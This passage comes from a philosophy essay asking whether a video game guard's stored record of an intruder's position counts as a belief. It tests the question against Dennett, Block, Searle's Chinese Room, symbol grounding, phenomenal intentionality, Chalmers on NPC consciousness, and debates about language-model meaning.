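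Players can also miss a pattern in a character's behavior. In *Halo* (2001), small enemies called Grunts run away when their leader dies. Pinchbeck quotes two of the developers, who found that nobody noticed this at first. They made the Grunts wave their arms, scream and often announce that the leader was dead, but estimated that even then fewer than a third of players connected the leader's death with the Grunts running away.

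Pinchbeck's argument is therefore about what makes players treat characters as having minds, as are experiments on when people ascribe minds to things. Dennett's test is how well players would predict the characters by treating them that way. The Grunts' fear would pass this test even if no player had noticed it. Every player might believe in the mercenary's hatred of bugs, but it would still fail.

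### A guard that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block argues that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and yet only one be intelligent, because they process information differently.

Block's example is a machine that holds conversations by looking up stored replies. Its programmers list every possible hour-long conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with everything said so far and prints the next line. The person would think she was talking to somebody intelligent, but Block says the machine has no intelligence, because it only retrieves what its programmers worked out.

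A programmer could build a guard that looks up each step in a table. Suppose there are four hiding places, the guard always starts from the same tile, and each second it either sees the intruder at one of the hiding places or sees nobody. With five possible inputs a second, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible input sequences in ten seconds. The programmer runs the ordinary guard through all of them and stores its steps in the table. The new guard keeps a list of its inputs so far, finds that list in the table and takes the stored step. It does not calculate a route or keep track of its confidence.

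For those ten seconds the two guards behave identically, so Dennett has to say that they have the same beliefs. Block was discussing intelligence, but someone who agreed with him could say that the new guard has no beliefs. This objection is less convincing here than it is for the conversation machine, because the ordinary guard does so little with its record that it is hard to say what the new one lacks.

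Dennett partly answers cases like Block's in *True Believers*. He points out that a small increase in what a system can respond to tends to make its insides vastly more complicated, unless it represents things efficiently. If the intruder could appear on any of 300 tiles, there would be 301¹⁰ possible sequences in ten seconds (about 6 × 10²⁴), and no computer could store a table of them. So when a system behaves sensibly in a wide range of situations, we can be fairly sure that it is not just looking up answers. This doesn't answer Block's claim about what is possible. It also doesn't rule out lookup tables for very simple characters, since a table with ten million rows would fit easily on an ordinary computer.

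### The same dispute about AI systems

Researchers who study language models disagree about whether to look for beliefs in a model's behaviour or in its inner workings. In a draft paper, *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that studying the inner workings is not enough. One common method uses a probe, a small network trained on the activity inside a language model. Researchers give the model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and test whether the probe can tell the true ones from the false using only that activity. If it can, that is some evidence that the model represents truth.

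Friedman and Duede think this evidence is too coarse. The probe might be detecting what experts widely believe, which would give nearly the same answers. It also might not distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating something as true for practical purposes. For example, a climber may treat a rope as unsafe without believing that it is, because a mistake would kill her. Beliefs depend on evidence and stay the same across contexts, while what someone accepts can change with the stakes. They argue that to find out which a model has, researchers need to see how it behaves when the evidence and the stakes change.

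The guard's record changes when the guard sees the intruder somewhere else, and nothing in the controller makes the record depend on how bad a mistake would be. In these respects it is more like a belief than an acceptance. We can learn this from the code without watching the guard, but we have to work out what the guard would do in different situations. Friedman and Duede seem right that finding a stored item that matches the facts is not enough to show this.

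In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* by jbkjr (2021), Rohin Shah asks why, if we have successfully predicted a system by treating it as an agent, we should expect this to work in situations we have not yet seen. He thinks we need something more, such as knowledge of the mechanism. For example, a player who had only watched chases in which the intruder stayed behind the crates might think the guard was determined to catch him. If she read the code, she would learn that the guard gives up as soon as it finds an empty tile.

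List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, notes that many people will find Dennett's test too dependent on the interpreter. He prefers to ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. We have very good reasons to view people as agents, because economics, history and the law would all have to be rebuilt if we stopped explaining what people do by their beliefs and choices. If the guard's studio stopped talking about what the guard believes, the programmers would lose a convenient shorthand but could still explain everything the guard does. So the guard has a weaker claim to beliefs under List's test than under Dennett's.

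## The view that the program's meaning is borrowed from people

A programmer who finds (12, 7) in the guard's memory knows that this is where the guard last saw the intruder, because someone at the studio decided what the numbers would stand for. Searle (1980) holds in *Minds, brains, and programs* that any intentionality a computer seems to have is only in the minds of the people who program and use it. On this view, the record means "intruder here" to the programmer and the player, but not to the guard.

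*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) quotes three sentences that Searle later used to make the view more precise. "I am now thirsty" describes a real state of the speaker. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech, since a lawn doesn't want anything. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" literally means "I am very thirsty", but its intentionality is derived, like a road sign's. On this view, the numbers in the guard's memory would have derived intentionality like the French sentence, and saying that the guard believes the intruder is there would be a figure of speech, like calling the lawn thirsty.

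### Searle's room

Searle was responding to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People who hear this will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts said that the programs literally understood the stories.

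Searle tests this by imagining that he does the computer's job himself:

1. He sits locked in a room. He reads English but no Chinese, and Chinese characters look to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching characters by their shapes and handing other characters back.
3. Without his knowing it, they call the batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules the program, and the characters he hands back the answers.
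4. He and the programmers get so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
5. He still doesn't understand a word of the Chinese stories. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he does understand, so he knows what is missing.
6. A computer running the program has nothing that he doesn't have. So running the program is not enough for understanding.

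Searle argues that nothing thinks just because it runs the right program, since a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but no semantics, or meaning. He accepts that machines can think. He says that our brains are machines that do, and that other materials might turn out to think too.

### The guard's controller on paper

Nobody could really run a Chinese conversation this way at a normal speed, but the guard's controller is short enough to try. Suppose a woman in an office has a sheet of paper with three boxes, A, B and C. She receives a series of slips with five numbers on each, and she follows these rules:

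- If the first number is 1, copy the second and third numbers into A and B, and write 100 in C.
- If the first number is 0, subtract 5 from C. If C is now below 30, clear the boxes.
- If A is larger than the fourth number, hand out card 1. If A is smaller, hand out card 2.
- If A equals the fourth number, compare B with the fifth in the same way and hand out card 3 or 4.
- If both pairs match, hand out card 5 and clear the boxes.

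A few more rules apply while the boxes are empty. The first slip reads 1, 12, 7, 2, 7, so she writes 12, 7 and 100 in the boxes and hands out card 1. The next slip reads 0, 0, 0, 3, 7. She changes 100 to 95 and hands out card 1 again. By the eleventh slip, which reads 0, 0, 0, 12, 7, box C is down to 50 and both pairs match. She hands out card 5 and clears the boxes.

A guard on a screen in another building has walked ten tiles to some crates and searched behind them. The woman did everything the controller does and saw everything it stores, but she never thought of an intruder. So carrying out the rules doesn't require any idea of what the numbers are about, which makes it natural to say that only the people watching the screen have such an idea.

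But the 12 and the 7 in her boxes could still be about the intruder. The woman is playing the part of the processor, not the guard, and nobody claimed that the processor believed anything. On Shea's theory, the cells in a frog's eye represent flying food although no cell knows anything about food. A tracking theorist can say the same about the boxes.

The guard also doesn't need to understand a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that a fancy robot might have the beliefs and desires of a dog without understanding language. Someone could accept everything Searle says about Chinese and still wonder whether the guard has mental states. But Searle wants a broader conclusion, because he is attacking the functionalist idea that a state's causal role makes it a mental state.

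### Whether the whole system has the belief

The most common reply to Searle is that the man in the room is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Similarly, the woman could memorise her rules and remember the three numbers without learning anything about an intruder.

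This answer has a gap, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A woman's heart may weigh 300 grams, though she weighs much more. So her ignorance doesn't prove that nothing going on inside her is about an intruder. Searle replies that the only reason for crediting some part of the man with understanding is that the right answers come out, and whether right answers are enough to show understanding is what's in dispute. He adds that his stomach also processes information under some description, and nobody thinks it understands anything.

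A tracking theorist can exclude the stomach by requiring states that stand in for things elsewhere and guide what the system does. But this no longer defends the program alone, because it adds links between the program and other things.

In the guard's case, those links were always outside the woman. The sight test, the crates and the intruder are still in the game after she has memorised the controller, and her slips depend on them. To get the whole system into her head, she would have to memorise the rest of the game too. So anyone who defends the guard by appealing to the whole system has to count the guard's senses and surroundings as part of it.

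### A robot in a simulated warehouse

Some of Searle's critics suggested putting the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this suggestion with causal theories of reference, on which causes help to determine what a word refers to. Searle says these critics already concede his main point, because they add something to the handling of symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs. He doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before.

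The woman with the slips is already in that position. The first number on each slip comes from the guard's sight test, and her cards move the guard's legs. If Searle's answer works for the robot, it works for the guard too. But the answer assumes that a link to the world can give a symbol meaning only if whoever handles the symbol knows about the link. Tracking theorists deny this, so they can accept that Searle would be ignorant inside the robot and still say that the robot's states are about what its camera records.

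The guard is a poor analogue of the robot in any case, because its controller only copies a position that the program already has, whereas the robot's camera turns light from a real object into symbols.

Searle also points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to drench us, and asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. This argument isn't decisive, because some simulated activities are also real ones. A program that simulates a cashier adding up a bill produces the actual total. Storing a location and using it to find something may be more like adding than like raining. Searle can accept this comparison, since he thinks his desk adding machine can calculate but has no intentionality.

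He also says that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would reasonably take it to have a mind until we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. We credit dogs with mental states, he says, because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do and because they are made of much the same stuff as us. Neither reason applies to the guard, since we can make sense of what it does by reading its code and it isn't made of anything like us. Still, as Shevlin argued about language models, a full account of a procedure doesn't automatically exclude a psychological description, so being able to read the guard's code doesn't settle whether it has mental states.

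### Whether simulated sight can ground a symbol

In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad used the name *symbol grounding problem* for the difficulty of connecting symbols with the things they stand for. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every string of characters she looked up would lead only to more characters.

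Harnad's solution was to tie some basic symbols to the senses. Someone who has seen horses stores something like the patterns they cast on her eyes, and she learns which features of those patterns distinguish horses from other things. "Horse" then becomes her name for a category she can recognise by sight. She can learn "stripes" in the same way. If someone then tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she can recognise a zebra the first time she sees one.

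The guard does none of this. Its sight test is given a particular object, the intruder, and checks only whether anything is in the way, so the guard never has to tell an intruder from a crate. Duncan, the virtual terrier, does a little better because he has to find the sheep in a picture, although its special colour identifies it for him. A character that learned from many pictures to recognise an intruder by his shape would come much closer to what Harnad had in mind.

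Even then, the pictures would show a simulated intruder. Harnad's account starts with real objects affecting someone's senses, so it may not cover this case. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, thinks intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated.

Although Dretske is a tracking theorist, he agrees with Searle in *Machines and the mental* (1985) that present computers lack something essential. He argues that if a machine's symbols get their meaning only from what we use them to communicate, that meaning is irrelevant to what the machine does with them. The guard's walking routine fits this description, since it compares pairs of numbers and would do so whatever they stood for. The programmer, not the guard, understood that the record shows where the intruder was, and she connected it to the walking routine for that reason.

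Dretske thought that a machine could acquire meaning of its own by learning, though it couldn't have any when it was first built. On that view, the *Black & White* creature might acquire such meaning, but the warehouse guard can't. Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period when a symbol is acquiring its meaning and the later period when the learner can misapply it, and that nothing marks the end of the first period. The creature illustrates the problem, because its owner can keep training it with slaps and strokes for the whole game.

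### The same numbers in a stockroom

After an hour, the woman might notice that the last two numbers on the slips keep getting closer to the numbers in her boxes. She could guess that one thing was catching up with another, but she couldn't tell what either was, and the slips might even be coming from a shop that sells tea and coffee.

| On the paper | In the game | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The first number is 1 | The guard sees the intruder | The manager sets new stock levels |
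| 12 and 7 in boxes A and B | The tile where the guard saw the intruder | The shop should have 12 boxes of tea and 7 of coffee |
| The number in box C | The guard's confidence | How much longer the order is valid |
| 2 and 7 at the end of the slip | The guard's own tile | The shop has 2 boxes of tea and 7 of coffee |
| Card 1 | Walk one tile east | Buy a box of tea |
| Card 5 | Search here | Close the order |

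If she gets one slip a day and a box of tea arrives after each card, the shop has its 12 boxes on the eleventh slip. Her sums are the same as before, but the record now has a different job as well as a different subject. In the game, 12 and 7 are supposed to match where the intruder is, like the detective's list in Anscombe's example. In the shop they are like the shopper's list, because the stock is supposed to change until it matches them. So the numbers and rules don't even determine whether the record is more like a belief or a desire.

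Searle would say that people determine the content in both cases. A tracking theorist would say that the connections determine it, since in one case the slips come from a sight test and in the other from a manager. Both agree that the rules on the paper are not enough, so this version of the test gives no reason to prefer either view.

A better test keeps every connection and changes only the labels. If someone renamed all the variables in a real warehouse's robot guard after kinds of tea, the robot would still go after people. But in a video game, the things the guard's variables are connected to are also stored numbers. A designer could leave the program alone and replace only the pictures and sounds, so that the screen shows stock levels on a chart and the player's key presses change the manager's order. The designer would have to find some meaning for the walls and the sight test, perhaps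 as rules about which orders get through to the buyer. The game would be odd, but every calculation would be the same.

The best argument that the guard's meaning is borrowed is that the designer has changed only what people see and how they understand it, yet a record that seemed to be about an intruder now seems to be about tea. A tracking theorist can answer that the record still keeps track of the item the player controls, and still goes out of date when that item changes unseen. If such an item can be an object of thought, the record may have some content of its own, but nothing in that content would make the item an intruder.

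### Whether human meaning is borrowed too

Dennett accepts that people's purposes settle what a machine's states mean, but he thinks our own states are in the same position. He gives the example of a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a state that means, roughly, "quarter here". If a worthless metal disc causes the same state, the machine has made a mistake. Suppose a firm in Panama then picks the machine because it will also accept Panama's quarter-balboas, some of which have the same size and weight as American quarters. The state now means "quarter-balboa here", and an American quarter causes a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

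Searle and many others would accept this about drinks machines but say that people are different. Dennett replies with a story about someone who wants to see the year 2401 and arranges to hibernate until then inside a giant robot that has to keep her safe. The robot must find its own energy, stay out of danger and deal with other robots, so she designs it to make plans that she can't foresee. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon her. If anything built for someone else's purposes has only borrowed meaning, then so does this robot. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes people as survival machines that evolution built to preserve their genes, so by the same reasoning our meaning is borrowed too.

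An obvious objection is that we can't have borrowed meaning from natural selection, because selection has no thoughts, whereas a road sign gets its meaning from people who already mean something. Dennett agrees that selection has no foresight and represents nothing. He still thinks that what an animal's states mean depends on what selection favoured them for, and that where this gives no definite answer, there is no further fact about what they mean. Anyone who believes she can tell directly what she means by "horse" will find this hard to accept.

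The story shows that having a designer needn't stop something from having thoughts of its own. It is less convincing as proof that human thoughts are borrowed. It also gives little reason to think the guard has thoughts of its own, because the guard is much more like the drinks machine than the robot. It can't make plans its designers didn't foresee or turn against the purpose they gave it.

### Whether a defence of language models covers the guard

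Cappelen and Dever defend language models such as ChatGPT against the charge that their meaning is only derived. In their example, Alex thinks that quarks come in three colours. She could not have had this thought without learning the words, which already had their meanings. Even the beliefs she forms by looking get their content partly from evolution, which shaped her eyes and brain to represent certain things. Alex's beliefs are still beliefs, even though much of their content comes from outside her.

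This part of the argument also applies to hand-written code. If Alex can have a belief whose content she got from other people, then getting its content from a programmer doesn't by itself prevent the guard's record from being a belief. But Alex also draws conclusions from her thought about quarks and asks questions about it, and the guard does nothing comparable.

The rest of the defence applies less well to the guard. Someone might say that Alex's thoughts are her own because she decides what to believe, or because she could choose to use a word in a new sense. Cappelen and Dever answer that language models do these things too, for example by giving a word a new meaning when asked. The guard can't do either. Cappelen and Dever also explain that a model's words connect with the world through the people whose writing it learned from, such as those who had dealings with Paris and wrote about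 it. The guard hasn't learned from anyone, and a programmer gave it a variable for the intruder's position.

Cappelen and Dever's main evidence for minds in language models is that millions of people find themselves treating the models as understanding questions, and stand by this when challenged. Someone who says her refrigerator is angry will take it back if a friend asks whether refrigerators can get angry, but someone who says ChatGPT told her how to get to central London will insist that it did. A player who says the guard thinks he's behind the crates would probably take it back if challenged, and say the game just sends the guard to the last place it saw him.

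Cappelen and Dever also reject the idea that people are only pretending when they treat a model as answering them, partly because pretending takes effort and people eventually stop. But video game players do pretend that there are guards to hide from, as part of playing, and they stop when they turn the game off. Cappelen and Dever also don't extend their conclusion to every program that seems to talk. They say that ELIZA, an early chatbot whose replies came from simple rules, never said anything and had no beliefs.

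## The view that real aboutness depends on consciousness

The woman with the slips can't tell what the numbers in her boxes are about, but she can tell what her own thoughts are about. When she sees a blue cup on her desk, the experience itself seems to present a blue cup, without anyone telling her what it stands for. Some philosophers think this is because the experience is conscious. They use the term *phenomenal intentionality* for the aboutness a state has simply by being a certain conscious experience.

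The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three versions of the view. To compare them, imagine a human guard in a real warehouse. He sees a burglar duck behind some crates and thinks, "He's in there." As he crosses the floor, his mind wanders to his supper, but he still believes the burglar is behind the crates.

- **Weak:** Some states have phenomenal intentionality. The guard's sight of the burglar may be one of them, but nothing follows about his belief.
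- **Moderate:** Every state that is about something either has phenomenal intentionality or gets its aboutness at least partly from states that do. The guard's belief can be about the burglar while he thinks of supper, because of its links to his conscious thoughts.
- **Strong:** Phenomenal intentionality is the only kind. While the guard thinks of supper, no state of his is about the burglar. He is only disposed to think of him again.

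Most supporters hold the moderate version. Someone could accept the weak version and still say that the video game guard's record is about the intruder because it tracks him. The other two versions threaten that claim. They cover all actual states but not all possible ones, so a supporter can allow that aboutness without consciousness might have existed, but they still apply to the guards in today's games because those guards are actual.

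### Why experience seems to bring its own content

Charles Siewert argues that an experience can be accurate or inaccurate without anyone interpreting it. Suppose it looks to the human guard as if a man is crouching beside the crates. His experience is accurate if a man is there and inaccurate if it is only a coat on a hook, and he doesn't have to decide what the experience means first. The numbers 12 and 7, by contrast, need interpretation, because they could also stand for an order of 12 teas and 7 coffees.

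Brie Gertler replies that Siewert may have the explanation backwards. Perhaps a state automatically comes with a certain experience because it represents a crouching man. Dretske's later work similarly treats conscious experience as one kind of representation.

Another argument draws on a thought experiment from Mendelovici and Bourget's *Naturalizing intentionality*. An exact duplicate of someone's brain appears by chance in a life-sustaining box in space, with no possible contact with anything outside. The brain tracks nothing, yet it seems that it would at first have many of the same thoughts and experiences as the original. The game guard, by contrast, tracks an intruder but presumably experiences nothing. Anyone who thinks the brain has thoughts and the guard has none has some reason to think that real aboutness depends on experience rather than tracking.

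But not everyone will react this way. Discussing a similar case of brains in vats, Robert Wilson objects that such reactions already depend on a theory and that opponents are likely to reject them. A tracking theorist who denies that the swampman has thoughts can also deny that the boxed brain has them.

The argument most relevant to the guard is about how definite a thought's content is. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts. A Martian who knew every physical fact about Earth might be unable to tell which of the two someone was thinking about, yet the person seems to be thinking definitely of a rabbit. Terence Horgan, George Graham and others conclude that consciousness must make the difference, because what it is like to think of rabbits differs from what it is like to think of rabbit parts.

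People who hold this view would expect an unconscious state to be indefinite in meaning, as the guard's record is. Someone who reads the code can know everything the controller does and still wonder whether the record means that the intruder is at (12, 7) or that the guard last saw him there. A human guard seems able to tell which of these he is thinking.

For this to support the view, thoughts must have a feel of their own, beyond any pictures or words that go with them. Horgan and John Tienson give the example of "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. They say that the two readings feel different even though the words are the same. Wilson instead compared two occurrences of the same thought, that George Bush was president. The first time, he had images of a speech on CNN. When he had the thought again after a short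 break, he noticed nothing distinctively Bush-like. This kind of disagreement seems hard to settle because each side relies on its own introspection.

The argument also implies that consciousness is something over and above the physical facts, since consciousness is supposed to settle whether someone is thinking of rabbits when all the physical facts together leave that open. People who think the mind is physical would rather conclude that the Martian has missed something or, like Dennett, that human thoughts are less definite than they seem.

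### What causal links seem to leave out

Mendelovici thinks tracking theories have a more basic fault, which she calls the "Real Problem". She argues that causal relations are not the kind of thing that could make one item be about another, as Woodward explains in *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, a review of Mendelovici's book *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018).

At second 5 of the chase, the guard's memory contains (12, 7). A sight test put the numbers there, they mark a place on a stored grid, and they will lead the guard to the crates. But no number of such facts seems to make the intruder present to the guard the way a burglar is present to a man who pictures him crouching in the dark. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of this worry, tracking does not explain how a tracked item becomes open to introspection, available for reasoning, or something that a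 subject "entertains".

The planner that controls the soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* uses stored facts to compare courses of action, and we can follow every step. So causal processes can apparently make information available for at least a crude sort of reasoning. The soldier has no awareness of the facts it uses, but a tracking theorist can say that it lacks consciousness and not content. The Real Problem gives her little reason to change her mind.

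Mendelovici also argues that tracking theories get particular contents wrong. Colour experiences track how surfaces reflect light. But purple looks like a mixture of two colours while blue doesn't, and Mendelovici and Bourget say that nothing in the structure of the reflected light corresponds to this difference. Similarly, some molecules that are chemically very close to the sweetener aspartame taste nothing like it. So what people represent in experience seems to differ from what they track.

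This objection is stronger against tracking theories of human perception than against a tracking theory of the guard, because the guard's record of the intruder's position has no look or taste that could fail to match that position.

Mendelovici thinks experiences of redness represent objects as having a quality that they never have. Woodward finds this just about believable for colours but much less so for moods, since the feel of grief would then consist in representing a quality that nobody has ever had.

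It is also unclear how consciousness could explain aboutness any better than causation does. Walter Ott objects that aboutness connects a mind with the world outside it, and that most versions of the view don't explain how a feeling could make that connection. Some supporters answer that consciousness is itself a relation to something outside the mind, such as a cluster of abstract properties. Mendelovici denies that we can assume aboutness involves any such connection. If she is right, a thought about a burglar doesn't need to be connected to the burglar to be about him, but many people will think this leaves out what they wanted explained.

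### One hard problem and three easier ones

In the 2023 paper that Piccinini was answering, Mendelovici and Bourget say that much of the disagreement comes from treating several problems as one. The "hard" problem is to explain the aboutness that people notice in their own thoughts and experiences. They distinguish it from three groups of "easy" problems, each of which can be raised about the guard.

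One group of questions concerns everyday explanations of behaviour. For example, if a player says that the guard searches behind the crates because it thinks the intruder is there, what makes this a good explanation? Another group concerns representation in the sciences of mind and brain, such as what justifies a neuroscientist in treating a cell as standing for a place, much as a programmer treats a variable.

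The last group concerns a feature of language called *intensionality*, spelled with an s. Suppose the burglar is the human guard's brother, but the guard doesn't know this. "He believes the burglar is behind the crates" is true, but "He believes his brother is behind the crates" seems false, even though both sentences refer to the same man. A theory of such sentences should explain why swapping one description for the other seems to change whether the sentence is true.

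These problems are easy only by comparison. In the comments on Piccinini's post, Jonathan Edwards asks whether one of the brain's representations would involve a million neurons, a thousand, five or just one, and says that neuroscience has no answer. We can answer that kind of question for the guard, because its record of the intruder's position is two numbers in a known place in memory. We also know how the controller uses them. So the easy problem about scientific representation is nearly solved for the guard, but someone who thinks there is a harder problem can say that solving the easy one has brought us no closer to finding a thought.

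Mendelovici and Bourget want a theory of aboutness to show that its ingredients are enough to produce aboutness, and to correctly predict what particular states represent. They advise people who want to explain aboutness in physical terms either to meet both demands or to say openly that they are working on the easy problems. They think the second course is more promising.

### What follows for the guard

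If the guard is not conscious, its record is not about the intruder in the sense that interests Mendelovici. It may still be a representation in the scientists' sense. She accepts that one kind of representation consists in causal relations, and she counts the early stages of human vision as an example. The guard's record would also be of this kind.

The moderate version allows unconscious states to get their aboutness from conscious ones. Searle, who holds a view of this kind, thinks an unconscious state is about something only if it is a disposition to have a conscious state. The human guard's belief meets this condition because he can call the burglar to mind again. The record in the game only disposes its guard to walk and search, so it does not meet the condition. Horgan and Tienson look for links between the unconscious state and the subject's conscious states, but an unconscious guard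 has no conscious states to link the record to.

Uriah Kriegel's version grants content more readily. On his account, an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter, perfectly rational and fully informed, would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. Such an interpreter might well ascribe "the intruder is at (12, 7)" to the guard's record, which would then have that content. This resembles Dennett's view, except that for Kriegel the record's content would derive from the conscious thoughts of the interpreter, who need only be possible.

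On this view, it doesn't matter how well a character tracks or plans. Duncan's map of probabilities and the soldier's planner mattered in the earlier theories, but without consciousness they only add more representation in the scientists' sense. Duncan is no closer to having a thought than the *Pac-Man* ghost.

The theory of phenomenal intentionality doesn't settle whether any of these characters is conscious. If consciousness consists in tracking or in having the right functional organisation, the theory and its rivals could both be true, and some game characters might be conscious. Even so, a trace of experience would not make the record about the intruder unless it was the right kind of experience. Suppose that updating a variable came with a faint, featureless tingle. Tomasik might count the tingle as a small degree of sentience, but it wouldn't present a man behind some crates.

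### What Chalmers said about game characters

In June 2022 the philosopher David Chalmers made news by saying that AI-controlled NPCs could one day be conscious. Asked whether they could in PC Gamer's interview, *Of course AI NPCs 'can be conscious and can have feelings'*, he answered, "My view is yes." He said nothing about the characters in existing games. The headline of Lilly (2022), *Technophilosopher Claims AI Game Characters Have Feelings And Should Have Rights*, implies that he did, though Lilly adds that they are not conscious yet.

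Chalmers's reason was that simulating a human brain in silicon would produce a conscious being like us. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025), who criticises the argument, quotes a passage from Chalmers's book *Reality+* in which the computer simulates every neuron and every other cell in the brain, all their interactions, and even the flow of blood. In *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers states the general conclusion that AI systems can be conscious.

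He defends it by imagining that surgeons replace someone's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute, *David Chalmers on Reality+*, he says he would argue that consciousness survives the change. He adds that he could be wrong, because nobody understands consciousness, and that if he is, a simulated world might be full of "zombies", beings that act as we do but experience nothing. In Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, he also calls the question open and controversial.

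Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch think that no program on an ordinary computer is conscious, because such a machine passes everything through a single processor and so doesn't integrate information in the way consciousness requires. If they are right, and aboutness depends on consciousness, then no video game character running on such a machine has thoughts about anything. Chalmers doubts their argument. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he says that 84 billion simulated neurons could still interact, and he doesn't see why it should matter that they do so through a common processor.

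The warehouse guard doesn't simulate any neurons, so Chalmers's argument gives no reason to think it is conscious. The argument doesn't prove that the guard isn't conscious either, because Chalmers doesn't claim that simulating a brain is the only way to produce a conscious being.

His zombies do show how much someone must accept if they make aboutness depend on consciousness. A future guard might run a complete simulation of a human brain. It would search the warehouse intelligently, remember the intruder's face and argue with its colleagues about where he went. If the simulation is conscious, the guard may have been thinking about the intruder. If it is a zombie, the strong version of the view implies that it has never had a thought about him, although it has said and done everything a thinking guard would.

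### Unconscious beliefs

Piccinini calls phenomenal intentionality a "nonstarter" as a general theory because much of what people believe, want and fear is unconscious. He thinks we should explain unconscious aboutness first and bring in consciousness only for the cases that need it.

Supporters can answer that an apparently unconscious state is not really about anything, that it gets its aboutness from conscious states, or that it is conscious after all. Mendelovici gives the third answer for a driver who gets home "on autopilot". She thinks he probably did experience the road but was not aware of doing so. She treats ordinary beliefs differently. In her view, someone who believes that the Acropolis is in Athens is disposed to accept that they think so if the matter comes up, but until then they are in no state that is about the Acropolis.

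Such dispositions may not be the right ones. Christopher Peacocke has discussed an objection on this point, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with its own example. A man says he isn't sexist, and his conscious thoughts tend to support this, but he behaves in plainly sexist ways. Most people would say he has sexist beliefs he doesn't know about, judging by his behavior rather than by what he is disposed to think consciously. A defender of the game guard could appeal to this example, since the guard's behavior is the only basis for attributing beliefs to it.

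In the comments on Piccinini's post, Dennis Polis takes a stricter view. He says that a person can be thirsty before noticing it, but that the thirst is only a bodily condition until the person becomes conscious of it. Piccinini answers that unconscious states with aboutness have been fairly uncontroversial since Freud. Neither is likely to persuade the other, because Polis uses "intentionality" only for something that involves awareness.

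In the more productive exchange with Mendelovici, Piccinini says he sees no real problem about whether his ingredients are enough for aboutness, since whatever explains aboutness must be enough for it. Mendelovici accepts the principle but replies that he still has to show that he has explained aboutness. That seems right, because a theory could account for everything a brain's unconscious states do without explaining what she finds in her experience of a blue cup. She doesn't dispute the science of those states. Piccinini replies that they agree on quite a bit, but that both conscious and unconscious states can be directed at things that are false or don't exist, which is part of what Brentano noticed.

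If Piccinini is right, the guard's record could be about something even though the guard isn't conscious. But it doesn't follow that the record is about anything. Piccinini explains original content by how a brain acquires representations, through learning in a body that acts on its surroundings, and the guard has never learned anything.

### Two people and one witch

In *A New Puzzle for Phenomenal Intentionality*, Clutton and Sandgren raise a problem about conscious thoughts themselves. Jack and Jill read in the newspaper that a witch is terrorising their village. Jack concludes that she has made the mares ill, and Jill concludes that she has been killing the sows. There is no witch, yet they seem to be thinking about the same witch and could argue about her.

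When two people think about a real person, a supporter of phenomenal intentionality can say that their experiences and surroundings together pick out that person. In Jack and Jill's case, there is no real witch to pick out. Most supporters would rather not posit a non-existent or abstract witch for them both to think about. There would also be an enormous number of such witches, with nothing to connect Jack and Jill to the same one.

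Jack and Jill can disagree about the same witch. If Jack thinks she is evil while Jill thinks she means well, she will appear differently to each of them, so a shared feeling can't be what makes both thoughts about her.

Clutton and Sandgren use a case about a hooded man in a bar to answer the suggestion that feeling similar might be enough to make two thoughts about the same thing. An onlooker sees the man and thinks he is tall. The onlooker also has an opinion about how well his own brother plays table tennis. In one version of the story the hooded man is his brother, and in the other he is a stranger who looks the same. The two thoughts are about the same person only in the first version. Since each thought feels the same in both versions, how similar they feel can't explain the difference.

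The witch example raises the same sort of problem. Suppose Jack and Jill investigate, and Jill decides that a second witch killed the sows, while Jack still thinks one witch did everything. Jack would say that his thought about the witch who harmed the mares is about the same witch as Jill's thought about the one who killed the sows, and Jill would disagree. A simple rule about similarity can't fit both answers, because two thoughts are either similar enough or they are not. Clutton and Sandgren grant that a subtler rule might, if the kind of similarity that mattered could change with the context, but nobody has worked one out.

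A supporter could give up the claim that consciousness explains thoughts about things that don't exist. That would be an odd concession, because when the thing doesn't exist, almost all that's left is how it appears to the thinker, and the theory was supposed to explain appearances best.

Tracking theorists might say that Jack's and Jill's thoughts are about the same thing because both came from the same newspaper report. Clutton and Sandgren doubt that thoughts about the same nonexistent thing always need a shared causal history, so this explanation may not cover every case. But a similar link is easy to build into a game. Suppose a faulty script gives two guards records of "intruder 3" when the level contains only two intruders. One record places him behind the crates and the other places him in the office. The program can treat these as conflicting reports about one intruder because both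 carry the number 3. A supporter of phenomenal intentionality will say that the number only helps the program organize the records and doesn't make them about anyone, but she still has to say what Jack and Jill have in common beyond a link of this kind.

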